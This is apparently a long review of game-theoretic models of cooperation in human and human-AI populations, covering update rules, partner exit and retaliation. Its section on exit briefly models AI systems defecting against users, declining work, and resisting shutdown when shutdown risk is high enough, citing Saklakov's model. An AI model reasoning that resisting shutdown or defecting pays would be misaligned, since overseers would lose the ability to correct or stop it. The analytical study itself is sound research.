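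In a population of 20, a single tit-for-tat player's share is 5 per cent, below the threshold of 1/17, so the replicator equation predicts certain extinction. In the Moran process with β = 1 and payoffs averaged per round, the strategy takes over the population about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if payoffs made no difference. In a population this small, tit for tat needs three players to earn the higher payoff, and it often reaches three by chance.

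Pairwise copying works differently. A player compares its own payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)).

If the role model earns 2 points more, the player copies it with probability 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 0.1. At β = 0, the player copies half the time whatever the payoffs are. This is the Boltzmann formula with β in place of 1/τ, except that the player compares its payoff with another player's instead of comparing two of its own moves.

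For the contest above, pairwise copying gives the same 13 per cent as the Moran process. Both figures depend on the units of payoff. If a modeller entered the total payoff of each match instead of the average per round, and left β at 1, every payoff difference would be ten times as large and the result would be 8 per cent.

Chance can also undo cooperation that looks secure. In a population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, everyone earns the same, so the share of each type can drift at random. García and Traulsen describe how unconditional cooperators can become common this way, after which defectors invade. In the example game at δ = 0.9, defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed 44 per cent of the population, because a lone defector then earns more than the 30 that everyone else gets.

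### What the rules could mean for AI

Biologists designed the replicator equation and the Moran process for organisms that reproduce, and modellers of human behaviour reinterpret them as imitation. These and other update rules could also describe how AI systems change. Q-learning resembles training by reward. The Moran process could represent a developer replacing one system with a copy of a more successful one. The replicator equation could describe customers gradually switching to the products that serve them best, and pairwise copying could describe a company adopting a rival's methods.

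For each reading, the modeller must decide separately whose payoff drives the change. Suppose customers play the example game against an AI and keep the version that gives them more points. They will favour a cooperative AI, which gives them 3 points instead of 0 if they cooperate and 5 instead of 1 if they defect. Now suppose the AI plays against outsiders on the customer's behalf, as a negotiating agent might. The customer then receives the AI's own payoff, and a version that defects always earns more in a single round, so the same customers will favour a defecting AI under the same update rule.

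Retraining adds a feedback loop that none of these rules includes. Han and colleagues observe that developers train AI systems on data about people, the systems then influence what people do, and this behaviour goes into the next set of training data. They also treat training on human feedback as a kind of cultural selection, in which machine behaviour survives if people prefer it. They identify another gap in the models, which usually treat artificial players as independent even though one company may own many of them. If half the players in a simulation are copies of one system, a single update could raise the share playing tit for tat from zero to far above 1/17, or eliminate the strategy among those copies just as quickly.

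Differences in speed can change the outcome even when both sides follow the same rule. Suppose people play only with AIs and AIs only with people, with the payoffs used above. Tit for tat spreads among people if more than 1/17 (about 6 per cent) of the AIs use it, and among AIs if more than 1/17 of the people do. If 4 per cent of people and 10 per cent of AIs use it at the start, cooperation begins to grow among people and shrink among AIs, and the outcome depends on which group's share crosses 1/17 first. Solving the two replicator equations together shows that cooperation takes over if the AIs adapt less than about 2.7 times as fast as the people. If they adapt faster, they abandon cooperation before enough people have taken it up, and everyone ends up defecting.

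Fast AI adaptation is not always harmful. If 10 per cent of people and 4 per cent of AIs use tit for tat at the start, AIs that adapt quickly take up cooperation before people give it up. A model that updates both groups at the same speed would predict cooperation in both cases.

### Fixed AI players among adapting people

Han and colleagues note that the simplest hybrid models avoid these difficulties by hard-coding the AI players' behaviour. Researchers can then isolate how a given kind of AI affects the people around it.

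*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) compares three policies for AI behaviour. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to contribute 1 unit to a common pot, which is then multiplied by r and shared equally among everyone in the group. In a group of five, a player gets back r/5 of their own contribution, so contributing leaves the player worse off when r is below 5, even though the group as a whole gains when r is above 1.

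The simulation has 1,024 human players, each with its own probability of contributing. Players who earn more leave more offspring in the next generation, and mutation occasionally replaces a player's probability with a random one. AI agents replace a share ρ of each player's four neighbours. Hintze and Adami ran the model for 10,000 generations and averaged the results for the first policy over 100 repetitions.

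That policy requires every AI to contribute. The added cooperative machines raised total cooperation, but people still began to contribute only when r reached about 5. This is because the AIs' contributions benefit everyone in the group equally, including those who contribute nothing.

The second policy lets each player control the AIs around it. Players evolved to make the AIs contribute, at the AIs' expense, and kept defecting themselves.

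Under the third policy, the AIs copy the player. A player who contributes now brings in 4ρ further contributions on average, so the condition for contributing becomes

r ≥ 5/(4ρ + 1).

The threshold for r falls to 2.5 if a quarter of the neighbours are AIs and to 1.67 if half are. If all of them are AIs, the dilemma disappears. The simulations matched the formula.

This result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because the mimicking AIs multiply whatever the player contributes and their contributions aren't deducted from anyone's payoff. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that their AIs observe and copy without error. The AIs also copy the player's disposition in the same round, whereas a real AI would have to observe the player first and respond later. It would then be playing something like tit for tat, and its effect would depend on the probability of another round.

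*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) takes a more favourable view of AIs that always cooperate. It simulates 100 people and up to 100 AIs playing a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player a benefit b. A samaritan AI cooperates with everyone, while a discriminatory AI cooperates only with cooperators, whom it always recognises. People adapt by pairwise copying, and they can copy AIs as well as each other. In Hintze and Adami's model, by contrast, players inherit strategies only from other players, so they can never copy a cooperative AI.

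Samaritans barely change the payoffs here either. Cooperating lowers a person's payoff by about 1 point with or without them. But they make a defector more likely to encounter a cooperator when choosing whom to copy. This has less effect at higher β, because people then give more weight to payoffs and are less likely to copy a cooperator who earns less. With b = 2 and 20 samaritans, the model's copying probabilities push the number of cooperating people towards 100 when β is 0.1. The upward and downward pushes balance at about 11 cooperating people when β is 1, and at about 2 when β is 2.5.

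Discriminatory AIs work through payoffs instead. A defector who meets one sees only defection, so it has no cooperation to copy, but cooperators earn more from these AIs than defectors do. With b = 3, cooperators earn more overall once there are more than 51 discriminatory AIs, and a high β then strengthens the effect of that advantage. Consistent with this, Booker and colleagues found that samaritans produced more cooperation than discriminatory AIs at β = 0.1 but less at β = 2.5. In simulations on a square grid and on a network with a few highly connected members, samaritans again promoted cooperation well when β was low but could barely prevent complete defection when it was high.

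Booker and colleagues describe a society with low β as slow-moving and cautious about change. That reading is doubtful, because β measures how strongly payoffs affect copying, not how often people copy. People with a very low β change their behaviour readily and almost at random. The same problem affects their extension in which people use a separate β for copying AIs. Setting that β to zero makes a defector copy a samaritan half the time, up from 27 per cent at β = 1 if cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 point, so it does not represent people who ignore machines. Modelling reluctance to imitate AI requires a separate parameter that lowers the chance of copying regardless of payoffs.

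### Fairness between unequal roles

In both of these models, every person faces the same choice. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies fixed roles, such as employer and applicant, using the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a share of a sum, and a receiver accepts or rejects it. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1, and receivers either insist on 0.5 or accept anything. Each role has 100 people, who copy only others in the same role, and the researchers add up to 100 AIs to each role.

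AIs that rejected low offers increased fairness more than AIs that made generous ones. A generous AI offers as much to undemanding receivers as to demanding ones, so it gives receivers no reason to become more demanding. A strict AI receiver makes low offers riskier. At β = 0.1, one strict receiver was enough to make both human groups fair. At β = 100, generous proposers had no effect, and Song and colleagues report that about 58 strict receivers were needed. They also report that about 8 discriminatory proposers, which offer 0.5 only to receivers who insist on it, were enough.

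The figures of 58 and 8 seem inconsistent with the model's payoffs. If all human receivers accept anything and there are M strict AIs, a low offer earns 0.9 × 100/(100+M) on average, which stays above the 0.5 from a fair offer until M passes 80. At M = 58, the model's formulas give a single fair proposer a chance of about 10⁻²⁹⁹ of converting the others. At M = 57, the chance is about 10⁻³¹⁵, which is outside the normal range of standard computer arithmetic, so the reported threshold may come from rounding. With 8 discriminatory proposers and everyone else unfair, a demanding receiver earns about 0.04 and an undemanding one 0.1. The demanding receiver earns more only when there are more than 25 discriminatory AIs. With these corrections, the ranking of the three kinds of AI stays the same, but the numbers needed are considerably larger.

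Song and colleagues also varied the payoffs and β. Mutual fairness was almost universal in about 88 per cent of the combinations with samaritan AIs, and in about 50 per cent of those with discriminatory proposers. The first set includes populations with both strict receivers and generous proposers, while the second has only one kind of AI, so these percentages do not show that samaritans are more reliable.

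### An AI without preferences

The AIs described so far are all players, even those whose behaviour never changes. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) instead gives the AI no payoff and no choice. Chance determines whether the AI is reliable or error-prone, and each user decides how carefully to check its output. Hila describes an AI's "defection" from a user's aims as a disposition produced by its training and design, not an intention.

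In this model, human users play the prisoner's dilemma with each other. They cooperate by checking AI output where it matters and defect by passing it on unchecked. Users move between five policies, from critical examination to default acceptance, depending on how much they trust the system, which errors they notice and how tiresome checking is. In one possible path to lock-in, users who care most about volume trust fluent answers, discover mistakes late and stop checking. Careful users then stop checking too because they cannot keep up.

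Hila gives a formula for this but no numbers. The value of a way of working is the quality of its results divided by the effort it takes, plus a benefit that grows with the share of people who work the same way. Suppose careful checking always gives quality 10 for an effort of 4. Delegating takes an effort of 2, but its quality falls from 10 to 4 as everyone adopts it and errors spread. Let the benefit of working like everyone else be at most 1. The values are then these:

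| | Others check | Others delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Delegate | 5 | 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone delegates, although all would be better off if everyone checked. Making the AI more patient or threatening to retaliate against it would change nothing, because it has no payoff. Hila instead suggests discussion among users and institutional rules, such as audits and requirements to disclose where a result came from. The model could still include adaptation on the AI side, but the developer would be the player that adapts. Hila says the developer can profit from output that looks trustworthy whether or not it is.

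## Exit: what happens when players can leave

In the models so far, two players who meet must stay together until chance ends the match. People and companies can usually leave a bad partner, and a simulation can let its players do the same. The effect on cooperation depends on what happens to the player who leaves. Some models give that player an outside payoff, a fixed amount for every later round spent alone. In others, the player looks for a new partner. Either way, leaving limits the losses from a bad partner, but when new partners are available, defectors can also find someone new to exploit.

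### Leaving for an outside payoff

Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, add an outside payoff z to the example game. Before each round, both players decide whether to continue. If either declines, the partnership ends and each player earns z a round from then on. The model has three strategies. Conditional cooperators cooperate until their partner defects and then leave, defectors always take part and always defect, and loners never take part. Strategies spread according to the replicator equation.

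A player with a cooperative partner can stay for 3 a round, or take 5 once and then live on z. This is the grim-trigger calculation with z in place of P, so staying is at least as good if

δ ≥ 2/(5−z).

The threshold for δ is 0.5 at z = 1, as before, and rises to 0.8 at z = 2.5. At z = 3, no δ below 1 is high enough. A higher outside payoff therefore makes it more tempting to exploit a cooperator.

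It also helps cooperators who meet a defector. These are the expected payoffs at δ = 0.9 and z = 2:

| | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects | Partner is a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 30 | 18 | 20 |
| Always defect | 23 | 10 | 20 |
| Loner | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Conditional cooperators earn more than defectors, whether their partner is a conditional cooperator or a defector. In the same game without exit, grim trigger spreads only if it starts above 1/17 of the population. With exit, even a single conditional cooperator among defectors earns more than they do, because it loses one round and then earns 2 a round while they keep earning 1.

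Khodarinova and Webb find that this works only if z lies between the payoffs for mutual defection (1) and mutual cooperation (3), and δ is high enough. When z is below 1, leaving is worse than staying with a defector, and the outcome again depends on the starting shares. When z is above 3, everyone ends up alone. Near the upper end of the range, a stable mixture can form. At z = 2.5 and δ = 0.75, it is 87.5 per cent conditional cooperators and 12.5 per cent defectors, with about 77 per cent of individuals living in cooperative pairs and 22 per cent living alone.

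The result depends on the assumption that two defectors stay together for 1 a round when both could leave for 2, a strategy Khodarinova and Webb call "rather pathological". If defectors also broke up after mutual defection, each would earn 19 in the table instead of 10, one point more than a conditional cooperator earns against them. Conditional cooperators would then need to make up more than an eighth of the players willing to take part at the start. Below that share, the population would drift towards living alone.

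*Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) models a public goods game in which players can sit out a round for a small fixed payoff and rejoin later. With groups of three, cooperation rose to about 94 per cent in a population that began with everyone always defecting. It stayed low when participation was compulsory or when the voluntary game lasted only one round.

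The population used three families of strategies more than 96 per cent of the time, although they make up less than 1 per cent of the available strategies. After a defection, players using these strategies sit out and defect, in either order, and return to cooperating within three rounds. When Chen and colleagues removed these families, cooperation fell to 71.5 per cent, and it fell to 40.2 per cent when they also removed the closest variants. In groups of three, the strategies can be an equilibrium when the common pot multiplies contributions by at least about 1.29 and the payoff for sitting out is not too high. In the compulsory game, cooperation mostly depends on a group version of win-stay lose-shift, which needs a multiplier of 1.5.

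Leaving can help cooperators even when it is unrelated to anyone's behaviour. *Cooperation in public goods games* (Wardil and Amaral, 2018) models groups of ten in which each player has the same fixed chance of staying for the next round. The groups shrink while the multiplier stays the same. Once a group has fewer members than the multiplier, each contributor gets back more than they put in. If players leave too quickly, the game ends early, and if they leave too slowly, it reaches its maximum length while the groups are still large. According to the paper's formula, the best chance of staying is about 0.77 for a limit of ten rounds and 0.98 for a limit of 100. The advantage would disappear if the multiplier shrank along with the group.

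Wardil and Amaral point out that if players could choose when to leave such a game, only cooperators would have a reason to go, because a defector never loses by taking part. That changes when players who leave can find new partners.

### Leaving for a new partner

Conditional dissociation is the option to leave a partner in response to what the partner did. *Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) studies it without any other form of reciprocity. Each player either always cooperates or always defects, and has a fixed rule for whether to stay or leave if the partner cooperates and if the partner defects, so there are eight possible strategies. Players whose partner leaves or dies join a pool of single players, who pair up at random without knowing one another's past. New players replace the dead and mostly copy strategies that earn more.

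The strategy that sustains cooperation here is out-for-tat. It always cooperates, stays with a partner who cooperates and leaves one who defects.

Izquierdo and colleagues ran simulations with 400 players and a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. From every starting point, cooperation almost disappeared when players lived for five rounds on average and became common when they lived for 50. When they lived for 20, a run could settle into either state and sometimes switched between them.

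Writing δ for one player's chance of surviving a round, the paper shows that cooperation can be stable only if δ is above

[√((R−S)(P−S)) + √((T−R)(T−P))]/(T−S).

In the example game this is about 0.91, which means an average lifetime of just over 11 rounds. Out-for-tat needs much longer lifetimes than grim trigger because a defector who loses one partner can immediately look for another.

Defectors in the pool mostly meet other defectors. At δ = 0.95, the paper's formulas give a stable state for the example game in which about 77 per cent of all players use out-for-tat, but only 41 per cent of those in the pool do. This is because players who use out-for-tat stay together once they find each other, while defectors return to the pool after almost every round. Both types earn about 2.63 a round, and 67 per cent of pairs cooperate at any given time. But if out-for-tat falls below about 7 per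 cent of the pool, it earns less than defection and dies out.

These figures apply when mutation is very rare. When 5 per cent of new players took a random strategy, in simulations with lifetimes of 20 rounds, 68 per cent of pairs cooperated in the cooperative state, compared with a predicted 86 per cent. People also seem to end up with a mix of cooperation and defection. In the human experiment in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, cooperation in the main treatment averaged 56 per cent over 60 rounds.

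Out-for-tat is also fragile when players make mistakes. Two cooperators who each defect by accident in 5 per cent of rounds will separate after about ten rounds on average. If they leave only after two defections in a row by the same partner, they will stay together for about 200. Qu, Kurokawa and Han (2021), in *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion*, simulated this kind of patience in public goods games with groups of five. Cooperation was highest when dissatisfied players always stayed if the round before had been satisfactory. It fell when players tolerated defectors regardless of what had happened before, and at the highest level of tolerance about 10 per cent of players cooperated.

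Their players always intend the same move, so none of them could take advantage of this patience. A player who deliberately defected every other round would never defect twice in a row and would average 4 points a round against a patient cooperator. Patience is therefore riskier with a partner who can work out the rule.

### How exit protects defectors

In a repeated game, the usual threat against a player who defects is that the partner will defect later. A player can escape this threat by leaving for a new partner who knows nothing about the past. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) gives the examples of a worker who shirks, quits and finds a new employer, and a borrower who defaults and moves to another city. If everyone trusts newcomers, a player who defects against each new partner and then leaves earns 5, the payoff for defecting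 against a cooperator, in every round. Trusting every newcomer therefore cannot be an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

Delay is one remedy. Suppose newcomers are always met with cooperation, but a leaver spends k rounds alone between partners and earns w in each of them. Defecting and moving on then pays

(5 + kw)/(1 + k)

a round. A loyal player earns 3. Loyalty is better when k is above 2/(3−w), which is 2/3 of a round for w = 0 and one round for w = 1. For w = 2.5 the wait has to exceed four rounds, and for w = 3 no delay is long enough. As with the outside payoff, comfortable solitude weakens the penalty for cheating.

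This calculation assumes that players don't discount the future and that loyal pairs never separate. If one loyal pair in ten breaks up by chance each round, loyal players also spend time alone, and the required wait rises to 0.8 rounds for w = 0 and 1.25 for w = 1. Izquierdo and colleagues find that delays in finding a partner do not undermine cooperation in their model, because defectors still wait more often than loyal players.

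### Opening rounds of defection

The other remedy is to make every new partnership start badly. Suppose everyone defects for the first n rounds with a new partner, then cooperates, and leaves if the partner breaks this pattern. Consider a player who has completed the opening rounds. Loyalty earns 3 a round. Defecting earns 5 now, but the player then has to go through n rounds at 1 with someone new before reaching the same position again. The two paths differ only over these n + 1 rounds, so loyalty pays if

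R(1+δ+…+δⁿ) ≥ T + P(δ+…+δⁿ).

Subtracting P(1+δ+…+δⁿ) from both sides and dividing by R−P gives

1+δ+…+δⁿ ≥ (T−P)/(R−P).

In the example game, the right-hand side is 4/2 = 2. With one opening round, the condition is 1 + δ ≥ 2, which no δ below 1 satisfies. With two opening rounds, the condition holds once δ reaches about 0.62.

| Opening rounds | Smallest δ for loyalty | Value of a new partnership at δ = 0.9 |
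|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 30, but not stable |
| 1 | 1 | 28, but not stable |
| 2 | 0.62 | 26.2 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 24.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 10 |

Each extra round in the opening makes cheating less attractive but lowers everyone's payoff, including that of players who never cheat, so the best opening is the shortest one that deters cheating.

The derivation assumes that nobody knows anything about a newcomer, that leavers find a new partner at once and that all players use the same n. It also assumes that nobody makes mistakes and that a player never dies while their partner survives. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara drop the last assumption. Each of their players survives a round with probability δ, so a pair survives with probability δ². Their condition rearranges to the one above with δ² in place of δ, so two opening rounds require δ of about 0.79. They also check the pattern against every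 other strategy, whereas the derivation here considers only a single defection followed by a return to the pattern.

They also show how such a pattern could start. In a population where everyone defects once and leaves, a few players can open with one defection, stay, and then cooperate. These players earn 1 against the others, as everyone does, and more when they meet each other. This strategy fails against defectors who stay with a partner as long as both defect, because they exploit the first attempt at cooperation.

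When newcomers open with different numbers of defections, fewer are needed to discourage leaving. A player who leaves might next meet someone with a longer opening, who will exploit the first cooperative move. In one case analysed by Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, with payoffs of 60, 55, 0 and −1 and δ = 0.95, about 88 per cent of players in the pool cooperate immediately and the rest defect for one round first. In the example game, a single opening defection could never sustain loyalty if everyone used it, but at δ = 0.99 their equations give a stable pool in which about 98 per cent of players open with one defection and 2 per cent with two.

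### Learners that discover the opening defection

In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) call such an opening a hazing period and look for the sequence of moves that loses the least payoff to it. In their model, the two players start over whenever either departs from the sequence. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) ask whether a population could learn this behaviour without a fixed restart rule.

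In the simulations, 20 Q-learners play the example game in episodes of 20 rounds. After each round, both partners choose to stay or leave, and if either leaves, both return to a pool for random pairing. Learners know nothing about a new partner. Each learner has one rule for the first round of a partnership and another, which can depend on the partner's last move, for all later rounds. It learns when to leave in the same way. The learners update their estimates after each episode with a learning rate of 0.05 and give every later round of the episode full weight. The results are averages of 20 simulations.

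| Episodes | First round with a new partner | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Learners quickly start to defect, then stay or leave only cooperators | A smaller shift towards defection |
| 100 to 10,000 | Defection continues | More defection, and learners leave defectors or everyone |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Defection continues | Leaving only defectors becomes the main rule |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Defection continues | Always cooperate and tit for tat replace always defect |
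| After 1 million | Mostly defect and stay | A stable mix of always cooperate and tit for tat |

A learner that leaves only partners who cooperate can exploit a trusting newcomer, avoid retaliation and perhaps find another victim. Staying after mutual defection makes sense early on, because a new partner would almost certainly defect as well. Once learners began to leave defectors in later rounds, cooperating in those rounds became worthwhile.

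Mutual cooperation stabilised only after about a million episodes and reached 75 per cent of outcomes by 5 million. About a quarter of the learners were still changing partners at each opportunity. When Russell and colleagues replaced partner choice with random matching, the learners quickly learned to defect. But random matching removes the option to stay as well as the option to leave, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of exit from the effect of lasting partnerships. Adding a condition in which learners had to keep the same partner would help to separate them.

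By the condition derived above, one opening round should not be enough in this game unless δ is 1. The learners did give later rounds full weight (δ = 1), so in the long run repeated cheating, which earns 1 and 5 in alternate rounds, averages 3 per round, the same as loyalty. Over a 20-round episode, cheating would earn slightly more. A loyal player earns 1 + 19 × 3 = 58, while a player who changes partner after every second round earns 10 × 6 = 60, provided every new partner cooperates in the second round.

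In this population, many new partners don't cooperate in the second round. A tit-for-tat player who has just seen an opening defection defects again, and the uncommitted players in the pool are often defectors. If a quarter of new partners defect in the second round, the serial cheat's total falls to 50. A loyal player loses only about 2 points, because it stops searching once it finds a cooperative partner. The same effect appears in the mixed population of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, where the risk of a worse partner makes up for the short opening. This explanation is likely, but testing it would require runs with a larger population or with less weight on later rounds.

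The unconditional cooperators matter as well, since two tit-for-tat players who open with defection keep defecting until one of them experiments or leaves.

When Russell and colleagues gave learners separate rules for the first, second and later rounds, most defected in the first two. Cooperation still became the most common outcome, but it reached only about 60 per cent after 10 million episodes. The extra opening round explains little of the drop, since it is only one round in 20 for a pair that stays together. Russell and colleagues attribute the rest to the larger number of strategies and frequent changes of partner, which make it harder to learn which behaviour leads to a lasting partnership.

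### What exit could mean between people and AI

None of these models distinguishes people from AI systems, so a modeller has to decide what leaving means for each side. In everyday speech, people use the word for quite different situations.

| Form of exit | What the leaver gets | What happens to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| A customer switches to another AI provider | A new partner, after some delay | The provider looks for another customer |
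| People shut an AI system down | What they can earn without it | Its payoffs stop |
| An AI system declines work | Its payoff from other work, if it has any | People do without or ask another system |

Switching provider most resembles conditional dissociation, but the delay k differs for each side. The customer's delay may be the time needed to move data and learn a new product, while the provider's is the time needed to replace a lost customer. A provider with a queue of new customers has k = 0 and can earn 5 a round by exploiting each of them once. If every lost customer leaves a one-round gap with no earnings, exploitation earns an average of 2.5 a round, and loyalty is better. The customers' freedom to leave deters the provider from exploiting them only if they are hard to replace or warn each other.

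If two AI services run on the same underlying model, a customer who switches from one to the other meets the same player again, without the history of their earlier dealings. A simulation that draws a new AI strategy after each departure would then overstate how much the customer gains by leaving.

Shutdown is closer to leaving for an outside payoff, except that the person leaving also decides what the other side gets. If the AI gets 0 a round after shutdown, and people shut it down only after it defects, it has reason to cooperate once δ reaches 0.4, which is below the grim-trigger threshold. If people may also shut it down without provocation, with probability p a round, the condition becomes δ(1−p) ≥ 0.4. At δ = 0.9, the AI would stop cooperating once p passed about 0.56. This ignores resistance by the AI, which can become worthwhile at a much lower risk of shutdown in Saklakov's model.

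A modeller could count an AI's refusal to work as either exit or defection, depending on the payoffs. It is exit if both sides are then free to find something better, and defection if the person has paid and gets nothing. Adding an option to exit to a simulation doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, since some language-model players never withdraw even when they can.

### When only one side can leave

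People can usually leave an AI system more easily than it can leave them. We can study the effect of this difference by changing Izquierdo and colleagues' model to pair each person with an AI and let only the people leave. As in the original, every player either always cooperates or always defects. People leave any AI that defects.

When only people can leave, those who cooperate and those who defect have the same partners for the same length of time, because both stay with cooperative AIs and leave defecting ones. A person who defects earns 5 instead of 3 with a cooperative AI, and 1 instead of 0 with a defecting one, so defection spreads among people whatever the AIs do. A cooperative AI then earns 0 and a defecting AI earns 1, so defection spreads among the AIs too. Cooperation collapses at every lifetime, whereas two-sided exit could keep 67 per cent of pairs cooperating at δ = 0.95 because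 defectors kept losing their partners.

An AI that can change its moves is less exposed because it can answer defection with defection, which secures it 1 point a round, but it still can't leave a bad partner. With two opening rounds and δ = 0.9, a new partnership is worth 26.2 points and permanent mutual defection is worth 10. The right to leave would therefore be worth 16.2 points to an AI whose partner always defects. An AI that people control completely, like those in one of Hintze and Adami's simulations, can neither leave nor retaliate.

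One-sided exit also affects whether the two sides can trust each other within a single relationship. Suppose people get 2.5 a round if they leave, and the AI gets 0. The AI has reason to cooperate when δ is at least 0.4, but people do only when it is at least 0.8. At δ = 0.7, a person who always cooperates earns 10, while one who exploits the AI once and then leaves earns about 10.8. An AI that could foresee this would defect from the start. Better alternatives therefore protect people from a bad AI, but they also make people less reliable partners when the AI is good.

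Opening rounds can protect the side that cannot leave. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) extends the work on hazing to games in which the players have different payoffs or moves, and notes that each player may then need a different amount. Suppose an AI can also defect and find new partners, and earns 2 from mutual defection instead of 1. For the AI, the right-hand side of the earlier condition rises from 2 to 3, because the opening rounds hurt it less. At δ = 0.9, the AI needs three opening rounds and the person needs only two, so the person has to play one extra round.

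The opening can also be unequal, like a free trial in which the AI cooperates and the person gives nothing in return. The AI earns 0 in the trial round, which deters it from defecting and starting over more than earning 1 would, and one such round is enough to keep it cooperating once δ reaches about 0.67. The person, however, earns 5 in a trial round and 3 in each round after it, so someone who can leave freely does better by moving from one trial to the next. The arrangement therefore works only if something limits how often the same person can start again.

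## Retaliation: how punishing defection sustains or destroys cooperation

Players who can't leave a bad partner, or would rather not, can still punish defection. The simplest way is to defect in return. They can also give up some of their own payoff to reduce the defector's, or start a fight that destroys much of what both sides have. A simulation needs a rule for each form of punishment it allows, and each rule has to specify four things.

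| Form | What triggers it | Loss to the defector | How long it lasts | Cost to the punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting in return | The partner's last move, or any past defection | 2 or 3 points a round in the example game | From one round to for ever | 2 points a round once both defect |
| Costly punishment | A defection the punisher can see | A fine of any size | Usually a single payment | A fee for each fine |
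| Open conflict | A defection, or the expectation of one | Most or all future payoffs | Usually for good | Destroyed value and the risk of losing |

### How long to defect in return

Grim trigger punishes forever, which is longer than necessary to deter patient players. If both players instead answer any defection with n rounds of mutual defection and then return to cooperating, a defector gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in each of the next n rounds. A player faced the same trade-off when leaving meant n bad opening rounds with a new partner, so the same thresholds apply. Two rounds of punishment are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three are enough if it is at least 0.54.

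The strategies that did best in Chen and colleagues' voluntary public goods game also rely on a longer punishment. In groups of three with a multiplier of 1.4, a player who withholds a contribution of 1 gains about 0.53. If everybody then defects for one round, that player loses only 0.4. If the group also sits out a second round for a payoff of 0.1 each, the defector loses another 0.3, and the total loss of 0.7 exceeds the gain.

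Unlike grim trigger, tit for tat stops punishing once the other player cooperates again. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 5 and then 0 over two rounds, instead of 3 and 3. The second-round loss deters the defection only if 3δ is at least 2, so δ must be at least two-thirds, compared with one-half for grim trigger.

Tit for tat's threat to retaliate is also not always credible. Szabó and Fáth describe Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame perfect equilibrium, which excludes equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. It requires each player's strategy to be the best choice from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a tit-for-tat player has just suffered a defection. If the player retaliates, the two players then take turns exploiting each other, which is worth 26.3 to the one who retaliates.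 Cooperating instead restores mutual cooperation, which is worth 30. Whenever δ is above two-thirds, a tit-for-tat player would do better not to carry out the threat that deters defection. Grim trigger doesn't have this problem, since a player who expects permanent defection can do no better than defect.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

As noted earlier, two tit-for-tat players who make rare mistakes cooperate only half the time in a very long game. The reason is that they keep moving between three patterns: both cooperate, both defect, or they take turns defecting. A mistake during mutual cooperation starts the alternation, and so does a mistake during mutual defection. A mistake during alternation leads to mutual cooperation or mutual defection with equal probability, depending on who makes it. In the long run the players therefore alternate half the time and spend a quarter of it in each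 of the other patterns. Their average payoff is

½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

The error rate affects only how soon the players approach the long-run average, so the length of the match matters a great deal. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of error, two tit-for-tat players average about 2.90 points a round at δ = 0.9, 2.53 at δ = 0.99 and 2.29 at δ = 0.999. A high δ makes cooperation easier to enforce, but it also gives mistakes more time to lower scores. Grim trigger, which GPT-4's play in such games resembled, scores even lower because only another mistake can interrupt the punishment.

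Generous tit for tat forgives a defection with probability g. To find how generous it can afford to be, consider a very long game without discounting and two ways of exploiting it. A partner who defects once gains T−R and then, with probability 1−g, suffers a retaliation that costs R−S. This does not pay if

(1−g)(R−S) ≥ T−R, or g ≤ 1 − (T−R)/(R−S).

A partner who always defects meets cooperation with probability g and defection otherwise. That does not pay if

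gT + (1−g)P ≤ R, or g ≤ (R−P)/(T−P).

The largest safe value of g is the smaller of the two limits. In the example game they are 1/3 and 1/2, so the player can forgive one defection in three. Discounting lowers the first limit to 1 − (T−R)/(δ(R−S)), because retaliation comes a round after the defection and counts for less. At δ = 0.9, or ten expected rounds, this limit is about 0.26, and opponents can gain by defecting against a player that uses the textbook value of 1/3.

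Within these limits, a little forgiveness recovers most of the points lost to mistakes. With g = 1/3, a mistake leads to an average of two further rounds of one-sided defection before cooperation returns. If 1 per cent of moves are mistakes, two players using this strategy average about 2.97 points a round over a long game, compared with 2.25 for two players using ordinary tit for tat.

Forgiveness is a disadvantage while defectors are common, however. At δ = 0.9, ordinary tit for tat spreads among unconditional defectors once it makes up about 6 per cent of the population. A version that forgives a quarter of defections has to start above 32 per cent, because it keeps giving defectors 5 points without getting cooperation in return. Generosity is therefore better at preserving cooperation than at establishing it, and a researcher who simulates only the generous version may conclude that cooperation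 cannot get started.

### Faults that look like defections

People who get a bad result from an AI system often can't tell whether it failed at the task or pursued something else at their expense. They may then retaliate needlessly for a failure or let a defection go unpunished. Simple error models leave out this confusion because they add noise to players' moves but assume that everyone sees those moves correctly.

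Suppose 95 per cent of AI systems intend to cooperate but fail by accident in 2 per cent of rounds, while the other 5 per cent deliberately defect in half of all rounds. After one bad result, the chance that it was deliberate is 57 per cent, and after two in a row it is 97 per cent. Waiting for two bad results in a row before retaliating therefore avoids most unjust punishment, but a partner can exploit this rule by defecting every other round.

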